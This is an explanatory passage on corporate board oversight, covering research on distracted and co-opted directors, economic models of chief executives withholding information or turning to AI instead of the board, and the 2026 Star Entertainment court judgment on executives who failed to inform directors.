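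The study covers 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 connected companies. In 843 of these cases, the surviving director had shared a committee with the person who died. When the death was sudden, shares in those companies fell by an average of 1.55%, while shares in the comparison group rose by a statistically insignificant 0.19%, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. The fall was larger if the shared committee was the audit committee, or if the board was already busy. The effect was somewhat larger for the 189 deaths of chief executives also studied, which affected 592 connected companies.

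A fall of 1.74% would cost the shareholders of a $1 billion company $17.4 million, which is a large loss to attribute to extra committee work elsewhere. The researchers did not measure how many hours any director lost. They inferred the loss of time from changes in committees and the damage from share prices. Investors may have overreacted, or noticed something else about these companies. But the connected companies' earnings later became less reliable and their chief executives' pay rose, which supports the explanation that directors were less attentive.

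### Illness, awards and trouble elsewhere

In *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, Masulis and Zhang (2018) looked at a wider set of distractions to directors at the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index from 2000 to 2013. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others happened at another company where the director had an important role, such as a takeover, a misconduct investigation or a change of chief executive. Masulis and Zhang left out cases where the two companies had a major business connection.

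About 22% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. A distracted director was 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of the board's meetings, and also more likely to leave the board within two years. When the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation, the logarithm of Tobin's Q fell by 3.76% of its median and return on assets fell by 2.9% of its median, so a return of 10% would become about 9.7%. The effect is therefore much smaller than the one Duchin and colleagues found for outsiders at companies that are hard to understand.

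Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and takeovers went worse mainly when the distracted directors had takeover experience. Distractions to outside directors with other ties to the company made no significant difference. A general run of bad luck would not produce this pattern. The results also held when Masulis and Zhang left out trouble at other companies that might reflect a bad director or a shared downturn, and used only personal distractions and events unrelated to poor performance.

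Attendance changed too little to explain most of the damage. If distraction is the cause, it must work mainly by making directors read less or bring fewer questions to meetings, and nobody observed either. Masulis and Zhang suggest that a distracted director finds it harder to gather information and so relies more on what management provides. This fits the shortage of reading time described earlier, but they infer it from company results.

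Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different events:

- Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, used shocks in unrelated industries where directors held other seats. Distracted directors attended fewer meetings, management became less active, and the companies lost value.
- W. P. Carey School of Business' *When asking a busy person can backfire* describes a study of directors who were executives elsewhere and whose own employers were doing badly. Return on assets slipped 2.7% at the companies on whose boards they sat, and market value fell about 6%.
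- Brown, Dai and Zur, in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, looked at directors who gained time. When one company buys another, the directors of the company it buys usually lose their seats. Performance at the other companies they served improved on average.

Masulis and Zhang also came close to replicating *Distracted Directors*, the study of deaths. They counted a director as distracted when someone who served with them on a committee of another board fell ill or left. The effect had the same direction but was weaker than for distractions that affected the director personally, which is a reason to trust the direction of the earlier result more than its size.

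### When a busy director is worth having

Directors with many seats also pick up experience and contacts. Brown, Dai and Zur could test how much these helped, because a director who loses a seat in a takeover gains time but loses a set of colleagues. The director's remaining companies improved most when the lost board had few connections to other boards, and did no better or even worse when it was very well connected. The lost contacts affected how well boards advised on investment and strategy, but not how well they monitored the accounts, for which time mattered more.

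This helps explain why studies of recently listed American companies, and later of companies outside the United States, found that busy directors do the most good at young companies. Such companies need advice and introductions, while large established companies need monitoring more. The study of deaths found that share prices fell further at young companies when a director became busier. This is consistent with the other studies, because a company that depends on a director's advice has more to lose when that director has no time to give it.

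Contacts may also need time to be useful. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) found that companies copied financial decisions, such as starting to pay a dividend or issuing new shares, from other companies with which they shared a director. The effect came mainly from outside directors with long service and relatively few other commitments. The result shows that directors carry ideas between boards, but not that their companies gain from it, since copying a decision is not always wise.

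Companies have mostly responded by limiting the number of board seats a director can hold. In 2006 only 27% of S&P 500 companies had such a limit, according to Falato and colleagues. *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies* (Marchis-Mouren, 2025) reports that 86% disclosed a policy on the subject by 2025, up from 68% in 2020. A seat count is a crude measure of the time a director has. A director with only one seat may be seriously ill, and chairing a bank's audit committee takes more time than being an ordinary member of a small company's board, though each counts as one seat.

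Shelby Gai and Yo-Jud Cheng studied what directors do on their boards, and summarise their findings in the Journal of Management Studies' *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?*. Oversight was weaker when directors held several leadership posts or sat on the same kind of committee at every company, and stronger when they served on a mixture of committees. An audit specialist who joins three audit committees may therefore be a worse choice, despite their expertise, than a director with as many seats on a mixture of committees. The three audit committees' busiest weeks are also likely to coincide, since many companies close their accounts at the same time of year.

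Lack of time could also change who makes the decisions. *Busy Boards, Delegated Decision‐Making, and Misreporting* (Ramchandani and Lilge, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a busy board tends to hand the chief executive a decision that a board with more time would keep. The Israeli board that learned of its new strategic partner from an update had in effect handed over that decision, whether or not lack of time was the reason.

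### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A director with plenty of time may still be unwilling to use it against the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple measure of this kind of capture:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. The reasoning is that chief executives have some influence over every appointment made during their tenure, and that the new directors feel some loyalty in return. On a board of ten where six members joined after the chief executive, co-option is 0.6, even if all six are formally independent. Co-option averaged 0.47 in a sample of about 1,500 American companies from 1996 to 2010, while 69% of directors were independent.

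When co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation above average, the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's departure weakened by almost two-thirds. The link almost disappeared when every director was co-opted. One standard deviation more co-option also added 7% to the chief executive's pay, or about $345,000 a year, without tying it more closely to results. Capital spending was 3% higher. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive explained more about dismissals and pay than the total share of independent directors, which explained little.

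Coles and colleagues had no reliable record of who had been dismissed, so they treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. They would therefore have counted a 58-year-old who resigned because of illness and missed a 61-year-old whom the board pushed out. Press reports would not have solved the problem, because in the Israeli minutes at least two of four departures looked voluntary from outside but were not.

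A harder problem is that co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, and good chief executives stay longer. A board may be right to forgive one bad year from someone with a long record of success. The researchers removed the part of co-option that time in office could explain, and the result on dismissals mostly held, though it was no longer statistically significant in one version that also allowed for other features of the board. The result on capital spending disappeared when they compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

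They also used the rule changes of 2002, as Duchin and colleagues had. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint new ones, who all joined under the sitting chief executive. These appointments therefore increased both measures, board independence and co-option. The results broadly supported the original findings, but the overlap makes both studies harder to interpret, because a new outsider who fails to challenge management could be uninformed, grateful to the chief executive, or both.

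Co-opted directors, those who joined after the chief executive, are newer on average, so they might be lenient because they know less about the company rather than out of loyalty. If so, their leniency should fade as they gain experience. When Coles and colleagues gave more weight to co-opted directors with longer service, the result on dismissals was about as strong as before, which suggests loyalty more than ignorance. The result on pay was weaker. Masulis and Zhang found that distraction did more harm when it affected directors who were not co-opted, which makes sense if those directors had been doing most of the monitoring.

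Later work has supported and qualified these findings. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 study which also found that co-opted directors make a chief executive's dismissal less likely. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with such boards innovated more. Research projects often fail, and a chief executive who expects the board to be patient has less reason to avoid them. The same patience would protect a chief executive whose projects fail because they were bad ideas, and a board that relies on that chief executive's reports may struggle to distinguish those projects from good ideas that failed.

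## Why a chief executive withholds information from the board, and how AI changes the incentive

Some economists argue that a chief executive has reasons to tell a strict board less, so shareholders may want a lenient one, even though it looks like a failure of governance. One of the Israeli chief executives described above stopped reporting the operating figures once they got bad. Most of the work on this incentive is theoretical, since researchers can rarely observe what a chief executive chose not to say.

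### Why a strict board hears less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) sets out the main model, which has four premises. Chief executives like being in control, so they dislike it when the board intervenes. They like the board's advice, which makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with them. Directors intervene and advise better when they know more. Directors depend on the chief executive for what they know about the company.

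The model then runs in four steps:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. The more independent the directors, the less it costs them to overrule the chief executive.
2. An unusual decision comes up, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the board knows already.
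3. The directors have time to investigate one group of projects. If they know which group matters, they find out which project in it is best for shareholders. They also decide how hard to try to take over the decision.
4. If they succeed, they pick the project. If they don't, they give advice and the chief executive picks, leaning towards a personal favourite.

Information improves the advice in the last step. It also makes directors try harder to take over, because control is worth more to people who know what to do with it. The chief executive therefore tells the board only if

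gain from better advice + gain from better-informed intervention ≥ added risk of losing control × value of control to the chief executive

When a chief executive shares information with the board, the gain from better advice is the same however independent the board is, but the added risk of losing control grows in proportion to the board's independence. A chief executive who values control highly will therefore tell the board everything if its independence is below a certain level, and nothing if it is above that level.

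Shareholders choose the board with this in mind. If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders can choose a fully independent board and expect it to be well informed. If the chief executive cares more, shareholders do best with a friendlier board, just lenient enough that the chief executive keeps sharing information. If the chief executive cares a great deal, shareholders may give up on disclosure and choose a fully independent board that relies on what it can find out itself. That last choice makes no sense when the chief executive is almost always the only one who has the information, and this is close to the situation of directors who learn about the company mainly from management's papers.

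A friendly board's second advantage in the model is clearer advice, because its directors share some of the chief executive's leanings. Directors who disagree with those leanings shade their advice to correct for them, and the chief executive knows it, so their advice is vaguer.

Shareholders can also split advising and monitoring between two boards, roughly as German companies do. If the advisers don't pass on what they hear, the chief executive can safely confide in them, but the monitors then have less information. Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders prefer a single board when the chief executive cares moderately about control, and two boards when the chief executive cares a lot.

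Making a single board more independent can backfire unless directors also get better access to information. This fits Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors did harm at companies that were hard to understand. But the researchers did not observe what anyone told the board, and Adams and Ferreira concede that the extent of information sharing would be difficult to test.

The theory also covers only chief executives who withhold information to keep control of a decision, not those with something disreputable to hide. Enron's directors were friendly to management by most standards, yet managers still withheld facts about the partnerships from them. A more lenient board probably wouldn't have persuaded Andrew Fastow to disclose his earnings from the partnerships.

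### How a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose a friendly board because it is useful to them. Hermalin and Weisbach's earlier *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) instead explains friendly boards as the result of bargaining by the chief executive.

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a board that sees the company's first results and revises its opinion of the chief executive. The board can then dismiss the chief executive, or keep them and negotiate over pay and new directors. Later it may be worth assessing the chief executive's ability again, and a more independent board is more likely to do so. This second assessment can only make dismissal more likely, so the chief executive prefers directors who won't make it. A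 chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace and can bargain for such directors.

The board will give up some independence more readily than it will raise the chief executive's salary. Directors think their present degree of independence is about right, and a small move away from the best level does them almost no harm, whereas an extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. A successful chief executive therefore ends up with somewhat more pay and a noticeably less independent board.

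This model is easier to test, because board membership is public. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists eight predictions and reports strong evidence for five. Two of the five are that companies add independent directors after bad results and that board independence declines the longer a chief executive stays. Hermalin and Weisbach are judging their own theory, but later work with much more data broadly agrees. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, 2017) describes a study by Graham, Hyunseob Kim and Mark Leary of more than 11,000 changes of chief executive between 1918 and 2011. The share of independent directors fell by 0.15 percentage points with each extra year a chief executive stayed, and it fell faster when the chief executive had done well early on.

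The effect is small, at 1.5 percentage points after ten years, or about a seventh of one seat on a board of ten. It disappeared after the American rule changes of 2002 and 2003, but long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board as well, so they may have achieved the same result another way. When a powerful chief executive died or fell seriously ill, the company's shares did 2.0 to 3.1% better than after the loss of a less powerful one. Investors apparently thought that some of the powerful ones had stayed too long. A later version, *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019), again finds that board independence falls with a chief executive's tenure, and falls more after good results.

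Both theories can explain boards that look the same from outside. Shareholders may have wanted a lenient board so that the chief executive would share information with it, or a successful chief executive may have insisted on one. Evidence on co-opted directors, who joined after the chief executive, can't show which explanation is right because it covers only when directors joined, without measuring what they learned.

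### A chief executive who can ask AI instead

Daniel Ferreira returned to the question with Jin Li in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025), a working paper last revised in August 2026. They describe it as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on corporate boards. In this paper, the chief executive worries about being replaced, because asking the board for help shows that the chief executive couldn't manage alone.

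The chief executive works to find a problem, such as a possible acquisition, and then assesses it. The problem's difficulty, x, and the chief executive's level of knowledge, z, are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody can observe either. An unaided assessment is correct if x is at most z. A correct assessment earns the company one unit of output and a wrong one earns nothing. The chief executive has time to check the answer, and so finds out whether it was right.

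If it was wrong, the chief executive can ask the board for help. Directors can solve a problem of any difficulty once they know about it, but their time is limited. Helping leaves them less time for routine compliance work, so the company loses a unit of output with probability η. The board's help is therefore worth 1 − η units of output on average.

AI can help in two ways:

- As a tool, it extends the chief executive's own ability. The assessment is now correct if x is at most αz, where α is 1 or more.
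- As an independent solver, it handles any problem with x up to √κ without the chief executive's input. Because of the square root, κ is the share of the chief executive's failures that AI can solve.

The board can't see whether the chief executive has used AI. In the main version, the chief executive also has no time to check the AI's answer, so must choose between asking AI and asking the board.

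Asking the board for help is a bad sign because only chief executives who have failed on a problem do it. Without AI, the average knowledge of all candidates is 1/2, but those who fail on a problem average 1/3 and those who succeed average 2/3. A new recruit would therefore know more, on average, than someone who has just asked for help. A tough board replaces anyone who asks, while a weak board finds this too unpleasant and keeps them. Shareholders choose π, the probability that the board turns out to be tough.

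### The chief executive's choice in numbers

Suppose first that AI is no use as a tool, so α = 1. The chief executive's knowledge is as likely to fall short of the problem's difficulty as to exceed it, so they fail on half of all problems. Now add an AI with κ = 0.25. Since √0.25 is 0.5, it can solve every problem in the easier half. But the problems that defeat the chief executive are mostly hard ones, and only a quarter of them fall in the easier half. Out of 1,000 problems:

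- the chief executive solves 500 unaided
- AI could solve 125 of the remaining 500
- 375 defeat both, which leaves 37.5% on which only the board's help could matter

A chief executive who has just failed doesn't know whether the problem is one of the 125 or one of the 375, so they have to compare the odds. Ferreira and Li illustrate their model with η = 0.4, which means the board's help works 60% of the time. For the chief executive, they set the value of keeping the job at 0.048 and the effort of finding a problem at 0.02. With these values, and without AI, shareholders do best with a bonus of 0.04 for a correct assessment and a board that is tough half the time. The table shows what each choice is worth under those terms.

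| After failing, the chief executive | Expected bonus | Expected value of keeping the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Asks the board | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Asks AI | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.058 |

Before AI, the chief executive in the model does equally well by asking the board or not asking, and is assumed to ask. A slightly larger bonus would make asking the better choice. With AI, the chief executive prefers to ask the AI, which is right 25% of the time, rather than the board, which is right 60% of the time, because the AI will not dismiss them. This is worse for the company.

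### How shareholders respond

Shareholders can win back the chief executive's confidence by raising the bonus or by making the board more lenient. To keep a board that is tough half the time, they would have to raise the bonus from 0.04 to about 0.069, an increase of 71%. A more lenient board costs them less, so in the new solution the board is tough only 23% of the time and the bonus falls to 0.032.

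The bonus falls because its main purpose is to make looking for problems worthwhile, and a chief executive who is less likely to lose the job after a failure needs less reward for doing so. But a smaller bonus makes the board's better answer less valuable to the chief executive, so the board has to become even more lenient. With the old bonus, a board that was tough 29% of the time would have been lenient enough.

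Using AI as a tool makes the chief executive more likely to succeed alone, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate them. The smaller bonus again makes asking the board less attractive. The next table applies Ferreira and Li's formulas to four cases, with α = 1.5 where AI is a useful tool.

| | No AI | Solver only | Tool only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive succeeds without asking for help | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
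| Bonus | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Board is tough | 50% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| Board replaces the chief executive | 25% | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Company's expected profit over two periods | 1.565 | 1.562 | 1.704 | 1.699 |

In every case with AI, the chief executive earns less and is harder to remove. The lower pay exactly offsets the greater security, so they are no better off. Shareholders lose when AI is only a solver, because the company keeps weak chief executives it would do better to replace. When AI is a useful tool, shareholders gain because the chief executive is right more often. Whether AI makes the company more or less valuable depends on the mix of these two effects.

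As a solver, AI cuts the chance of dismissal by more than half but lowers profit by only 0.2%, because the saving on the bonus offsets most of the damage. As a tool, it raises profit by 9%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company, but they show that oversight can fall a lot without profit falling much.

In all four cases, shareholders have made the board friendly enough that the chief executive still brings it every failed problem. AI changes the outcome just by being available, as a job offer can raise someone's salary even if they never take it.

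An appendix covers chief executives who have time to check the AI's answer before turning to the board. They try AI first, keep quiet about the 125 problems it solves, and bring the other 375 to the board. Because they now use AI before the board rather than instead of it, shareholders can choose a board that is tough 40% of the time, which is still below the original 50%. But one in five of the chief executives who never ask the board for help is now a weak one whom AI has rescued, and the board can't tell them from the others. A chief executive who fails unaided keeps the job 50% of the time without AI, 70% with AI and time to check its answer, and 77% with AI but no time to check.

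AI might also help find the problems. If it only makes the search easier, pay and monitoring fall further. If it can find some problems by itself, both rise at first, because shareholders must pay the chief executive enough to keep searching rather than leave it to AI. Once AI searches well enough, shareholders stop paying for the chief executive's effort, and pay and monitoring drop to zero.

### When directors have AI too

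An obvious remedy is to give directors the same technology. Ferreira and Li consider the case where AI raises the board's success rate, for instance by shortening the compliance work that competes for directors' time. A chief executive has more reason to ask for help when the board is better at giving it, so the board can be stricter without discouraging the chief executive from speaking up.

But it is not enough for the board to gain as much from AI as the chief executive does. Suppose AI acts only as a solver and also raises the board's success rate by 25 percentage points, from 60% to 85%. The board's lead over AI is then 60 points, the same as its lead over having no adviser before AI. The bonus has still fallen to 0.032, so a correct answer is worth less to the chief executive than before. The strictest board they would consult is one that is tough 40% of the time. Directors would have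 to solve every problem they were shown to bring that figure back to 50%. If AI is also a useful tool for the chief executive, with α = 1.5, even directors who solved every problem would not be enough.

AI therefore reverses the result only if it helps directors markedly more than chief executives. Ferreira and Li think chief executives may be more likely to gain the most, because directors start with a higher success rate and so have less room to improve. A stricter board would also be less useful in this model, because replacing a weak chief executive matters less when directors are good at making up for the weakness.

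AI could help directors monitor as well as advise, by letting them discover a problem that the chief executive has not mentioned. This changes nothing in the model, because the board is already friendly enough for the chief executive to volunteer the information. A chief executive who did keep quiet would, once found out, be treated just like one who had asked for help.

That last step is doubtful, because most real boards would think worse of a chief executive who hid a problem than of one who reported it, so the fear of discovery would encourage disclosure. Ferreira and Li accept that a board would make disclosure easier if it could prove concealment and write penalties for it into the contract. They rule this out because they assume that nobody can describe in advance all the problems a chief executive ought to report. That assumption seems too pessimistic for many ordinary matters, such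 as a missed budget, but more reasonable for an unusual strategic decision.

### How well the assumptions fit real boards

The model treats the board as a single person, but in practice a chief executive can telephone one sympathetic director with the right experience and never raise the matter at a meeting. This is a less risky way to get advice, and AI would then be an alternative to that director more than to the whole board. Directors also differ in what they dare to say. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Warther in which a director who speaks up against the chief executive may lose the seat if the others disagree. Such a board may be lenient even when most of its members have doubts.

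The directors in the model are also very able, since they can solve any problem they are told about. Ferreira and Li require only that directors' knowledge be high enough on average, but part-time directors short of time may not always meet even that standard. If AI becomes as useful as the board's help, the chief executive has no reason to consult the board, however friendly it is. With the values above, this happens at κ = 0.6, when AI can solve 77% of all problems by itself. The board could still monitor the chief executive, but it could no longer offer advice in exchange for information.

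AI differs from earlier advisers because a chief executive can consult it privately and at almost no cost. Chief executives could always hire consultants, but consultants send invoices and other people notice them. Privacy is less certain where the company records what its executives ask its AI systems, though a chief executive could use a personal account. Surveys that Ferreira and Li cite suggest that chief executives do have this opportunity, since top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025 and chief executives used it more often than other executives did.

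The assumption that the chief executive alone decides what the board hears is more realistic at an early stage, when the chief executive is choosing which ideas to pursue and can drop one without telling anybody. It is too strong for large transactions, because a board that must approve an acquisition will eventually learn of it, and finance chiefs, auditors and worried staff can also speak up. Even for a deal that needs approval, a chief executive could present an AI's answer confidently and not mention their own difficulty in reaching it.

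Chief executives might not realise when their own assessment is wrong, although in the model they always find out. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. A chief executive affected in this way would fail to ask for help without meaning to hide anything.

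The model also makes dismissal much quicker than it is in life. A tough board replaces the chief executive after one request for help, because a whole career lasts only two periods. A real board sees dozens of decisions and would learn little from one request, which it might even take as a sign of good judgement. Chief executives do fear looking weak, but that fear probably affects disclosure more gradually than it does in the model.

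Severance pay could remove much of the problem. In the example without AI, a payment of 0.024 on dismissal, half the value of keeping the job, would let shareholders have a board that was always tough. Ferreira and Li assume a limit on such payments and point to American tax penalties, which effectively cap them at about three times base salary. They also suggest a deeper reason for the limit, that generous severance would attract charlatans who bluff their way into the job, fail and collect the payment. If AI makes it easier to sound like an expert, companies may have to be more careful with severance, which would push them further towards friendly boards.

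The assumption that matters most in practice may be that shareholders can adjust the board. American rules on independent directors limit how far they can do so, though companies can still choose directors who are formally independent but lenient. If shareholders neither weaken the board nor raise the bonus, the chief executive in the example would take at least some failed problems to AI and not tell the board about them. Disclosure would then fall, which shareholders in the model prevent by weakening the board.

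Nobody appears to have tested the model directly. Ferreira and Li explain that a fair test needs an event that changes chief executives' use of AI but not the rest of the company's, because a general rise in productivity could alter boards and pay for other reasons. They also predict less independent boards where AI only produces answers, and more independent boards where it also makes answers quicker to check, a pattern that would help to distinguish their explanation from a general rise in productivity.

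## The Star Entertainment judgment of 2026: unread board packs and AI summaries

In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive faces no extra penalty for hiding a problem from the board, but Australian law can impose one. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, had breached their duty of care, largely because they had not told the board what they knew about a customer with suspected criminal links. The case is *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, named after the regulator that brought it (ASIC) and Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier.

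Lee dismissed ASIC's claims against Star's seven non-executive directors. But he rejected their argument that nobody could realistically read such long board packs in full. He also discussed directors who use AI to summarise their papers, although the case did not involve AI.

### Junket operators and bank cards

Star ran casinos in New South Wales and Queensland. Some of its most valuable customers were junket operators, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and usually arrange their credit. Junkets carry a high risk of money laundering, because the casino deals mainly with the operator and may not know where the gamblers' money comes from. Star's largest junket operator was Suncity, whose chief executive was Alvin Chau. According to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity grew from about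 A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Suncity had its own room, Salon 95, at the Sydney casino.

In November 2017 Star's directors approved a higher credit limit for a junket operator named Sixin Qin, and in February 2018 they did the same for Chau. They approved both by circular resolution, meaning in writing and without a meeting. *The Star decision* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the directors had some grounds for confidence at the time. In December 2016 they had received an independent report, commissioned by the state's casino regulator, that found Star's systems adequate for managing the money-laundering risks of junkets. A 2017 review by AUSTRAC, the federal agency that polices money laundering, was also positive.

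The other part of the case concerned bank cards. China UnionPay, a card network, banned the use of its cards for gambling. Star's customers used them for gambling anyway, through cash machines that National Australia Bank (NAB) had installed at the casino. The machines let them withdraw up to A$500,000 a day. ASIC put the total at more than A$900 million between 2013 and 2019.

NAB repeatedly asked Star what these customers were buying. Star replied that it ran resorts with hotels, restaurants and entertainment, without mentioning gambling. The most important reply in court was an email of 7 November 2019. According to Justice Lee (2026) in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, the chief financial officer, Harry Theodore, edited a draft and asked for "gaming facilities" to be changed to "world-class entertainment facilities" in an accompanying document.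 Paula Martin, Star's most senior lawyer, replied that the draft "looks ok". Lee called the finished email "badly misleading" and found that Martin had known it was false.

Martin was also the company secretary, and so was responsible both for warning the board about legal risks and for the flow of papers to it.

### What executives knew and what the board received

After the vote on Qin's credit limit, a director asked for a paper about him. It arrived in the December 2017 pack, which was 235 pages long, close to today's average. An appendix contained a report from World-Check, a database that companies use to screen customers. According to the report, Qin had reportedly been in detention in China in December 2012 over alleged money laundering. The paper itself did not mention the World-Check report.

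On other matters, the important information was not even in an appendix. The table compares what executives had with what they passed on, according to HSF Kramer and the penalty judgment.

| Subject | What executives had | What the board received |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the accounting firm KPMG, May 2018 | A finding that money-laundering risk was high and that Star had no documented assessment of the risk from junkets | Summaries without key findings, and a list of actions that management had agreed to take |
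| Salon 95, 2018 | An email about swaps of cash for chips, large amounts of cash and doubts about its source | For the July meeting, only a reference to concerns in the chief executive's report from May |
| Suncity, 2019 | A Hong Kong Jockey Club report that linked Suncity to "a number of criminal enterprises", and signs of interest from the federal police | A paper on press allegations about a rival casino, which left out what Martin knew about Suncity |
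| Bank cards, 2019 | A warning from NAB and Star's misleading reply | Nothing about either from Martin |

The 2019 paper on the rival casino came closest to deliberate filtering. Newspapers had reported that organised crime groups were operating at Crown, Star's main competitor, and had named Suncity. When Star's directors asked management for more information, a member of Martin's team drafted a paper that mentioned Suncity and Chau. Martin removed what it said about them before the paper went to the board. She later argued in court that she had to answer only the question the directors had asked. Bekier answered "Why not?" when a reporter from *The Age* asked him that same month why Star still dealt with Suncity.

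The directors also argued that it was unreasonable to expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived only minutes before it began (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*). Lee accepted that papers were too long and often late, and criticised the practice.

The length and lateness of the board papers explain only part of what went wrong. A director who read every page in December 2017 would have found the note about Qin, and a very alert one might have asked what the "concerns" in Salon 95 were. But the summaries omitted KPMG's main findings, and Martin had removed sentences from a draft, so no director could have found that information by reading the papers.

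### The findings, the fines and the appeals

Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires every director and officer of an Australian company to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would show in the same position at the same company. ASIC accused 11 people at Star of breaching this duty. Two of them, Theodore and chief casino officer Greg Hawkins, settled before judgment and admitted breaches.

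*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin. Lee found that Bekier should have told the other directors about the Salon 95 email by their meeting of 26 July 2018. By 16 August, when management had accepted KPMG's findings, he should also have recommended that Star suspend its dealings with Qin, Chau and Suncity until the board was satisfied about them. In March 2020 he saw a letter stating that the card transactions had no gambling component, which he knew was false. He should then have asked for all of Star's correspondence with the bank.

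Martin argued that she reported only to the chief executive, whose job it was to inform the board. She also claimed that she did not read emails on which colleagues had merely copied her. Lee rejected these arguments. He held that her duty was to the company, not the chief executive, and that she had a direct line to the chair. She had to make sure that the directors knew what she knew, but she did not have to stop Star from dealing with Suncity, or even recommend that it stop, because that was a decision for management.

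Lee set the penalties for Bekier and Martin on 17 June 2026. Another judge of the same court had approved those for Hawkins and Theodore in February 2025.

| | Fine | Ban from managing companies | What ASIC sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekier | A$700,000 | 6 years | A$1.3 million and 8 years |
| Martin | A$400,000 | 7 years | A$1.1 million and 7 years |
| Hawkins (settled) | A$180,000 | 18 months | The same, by agreement |
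| Theodore (settled) | A$60,000 | 9 months | The same, by agreement |

Martin's ban is longer than Bekier's because she did not oppose the period ASIC asked for. Lee wrote that he would have fined both more if ASIC had not already agreed to such light penalties for the two who settled. He also ordered Bekier and Martin to pay 45% of ASIC's costs.

Both executives filed notices of appeal on 14 July, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), so the findings against them are not final. *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Martin argues Lee was wrong to find that a reasonable officer in her position must have informed the board about the money-laundering and card problems. ASIC decided not to appeal over the non-executive directors, so their victory stands.

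Star was not a defendant in this case. AUSTRAC brought separate proceedings against it, and in October 2026 Star accepted the resulting penalty and said it could stay in business, according to *The Star Accepts AUSTRAC Penalty and Engages Lender WhiteHawk* (Tupikova, 2026).

Ferreira and Li leave out penalties for concealment because nobody can list every reportable problem in advance. The general duty of care applied to Bekier and Martin needs no such list, since a judge decides afterwards what a reasonable executive would have reported. The threat of a penalty may still be too remote to change much behaviour. Nearly eight years passed between the board meeting of July 2018 and the fines, and ASIC could succeed only because emails and other documents recorded what each executive had known. An executive who took a problem to a private AI account might leave a regulator much less evidence.

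### Why packs grow, and why their length is no excuse

Lee's judgment on liability describes how board packs have changed. AICD's *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes much of the description. In Lee's account, a pack was once "a modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" and has become "an electronic publishing project". Each document may be sensible on its own, but together the executive summaries, detailed papers, annexures and technical appendices are "oppressive". Directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning what looks important, and assuming that management would have highlighted anything alarming.

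The December 2017 pack shows how that assumption can fail. A director had asked for the paper on Qin, so it probably looked more important than most. But the most worrying fact was in an attached database report that the paper did not mention. A director who relied on management to highlight problems would have had no reason to open it.

Lee blamed both directors and managers for the growth of packs. Directors ask for more information, and the managers who prepare the papers are tempted to include everything. A long pack informs the board, but it also protects the people who wrote it. If a risk later turns into a scandal, a manager can point to the page that mentioned it, and the director who missed that page has to explain why. Managers therefore have a reason to add material and very little reason to remove any. The company secretaries and finance chiefs in the British guidance described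 earlier attributed the same habit to vague instructions. Lee's explanation is less charitable and suggests that clearer instructions would not be enough to stop it.

The non-executive directors argued that they could not realistically absorb everything in such packs or see the importance of details buried in them. Lee did not accept this. *Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, quotes his answer that directors "cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information". They must take reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management, mainly by reading the papers. If there is too much to read, they must get the pack changed.

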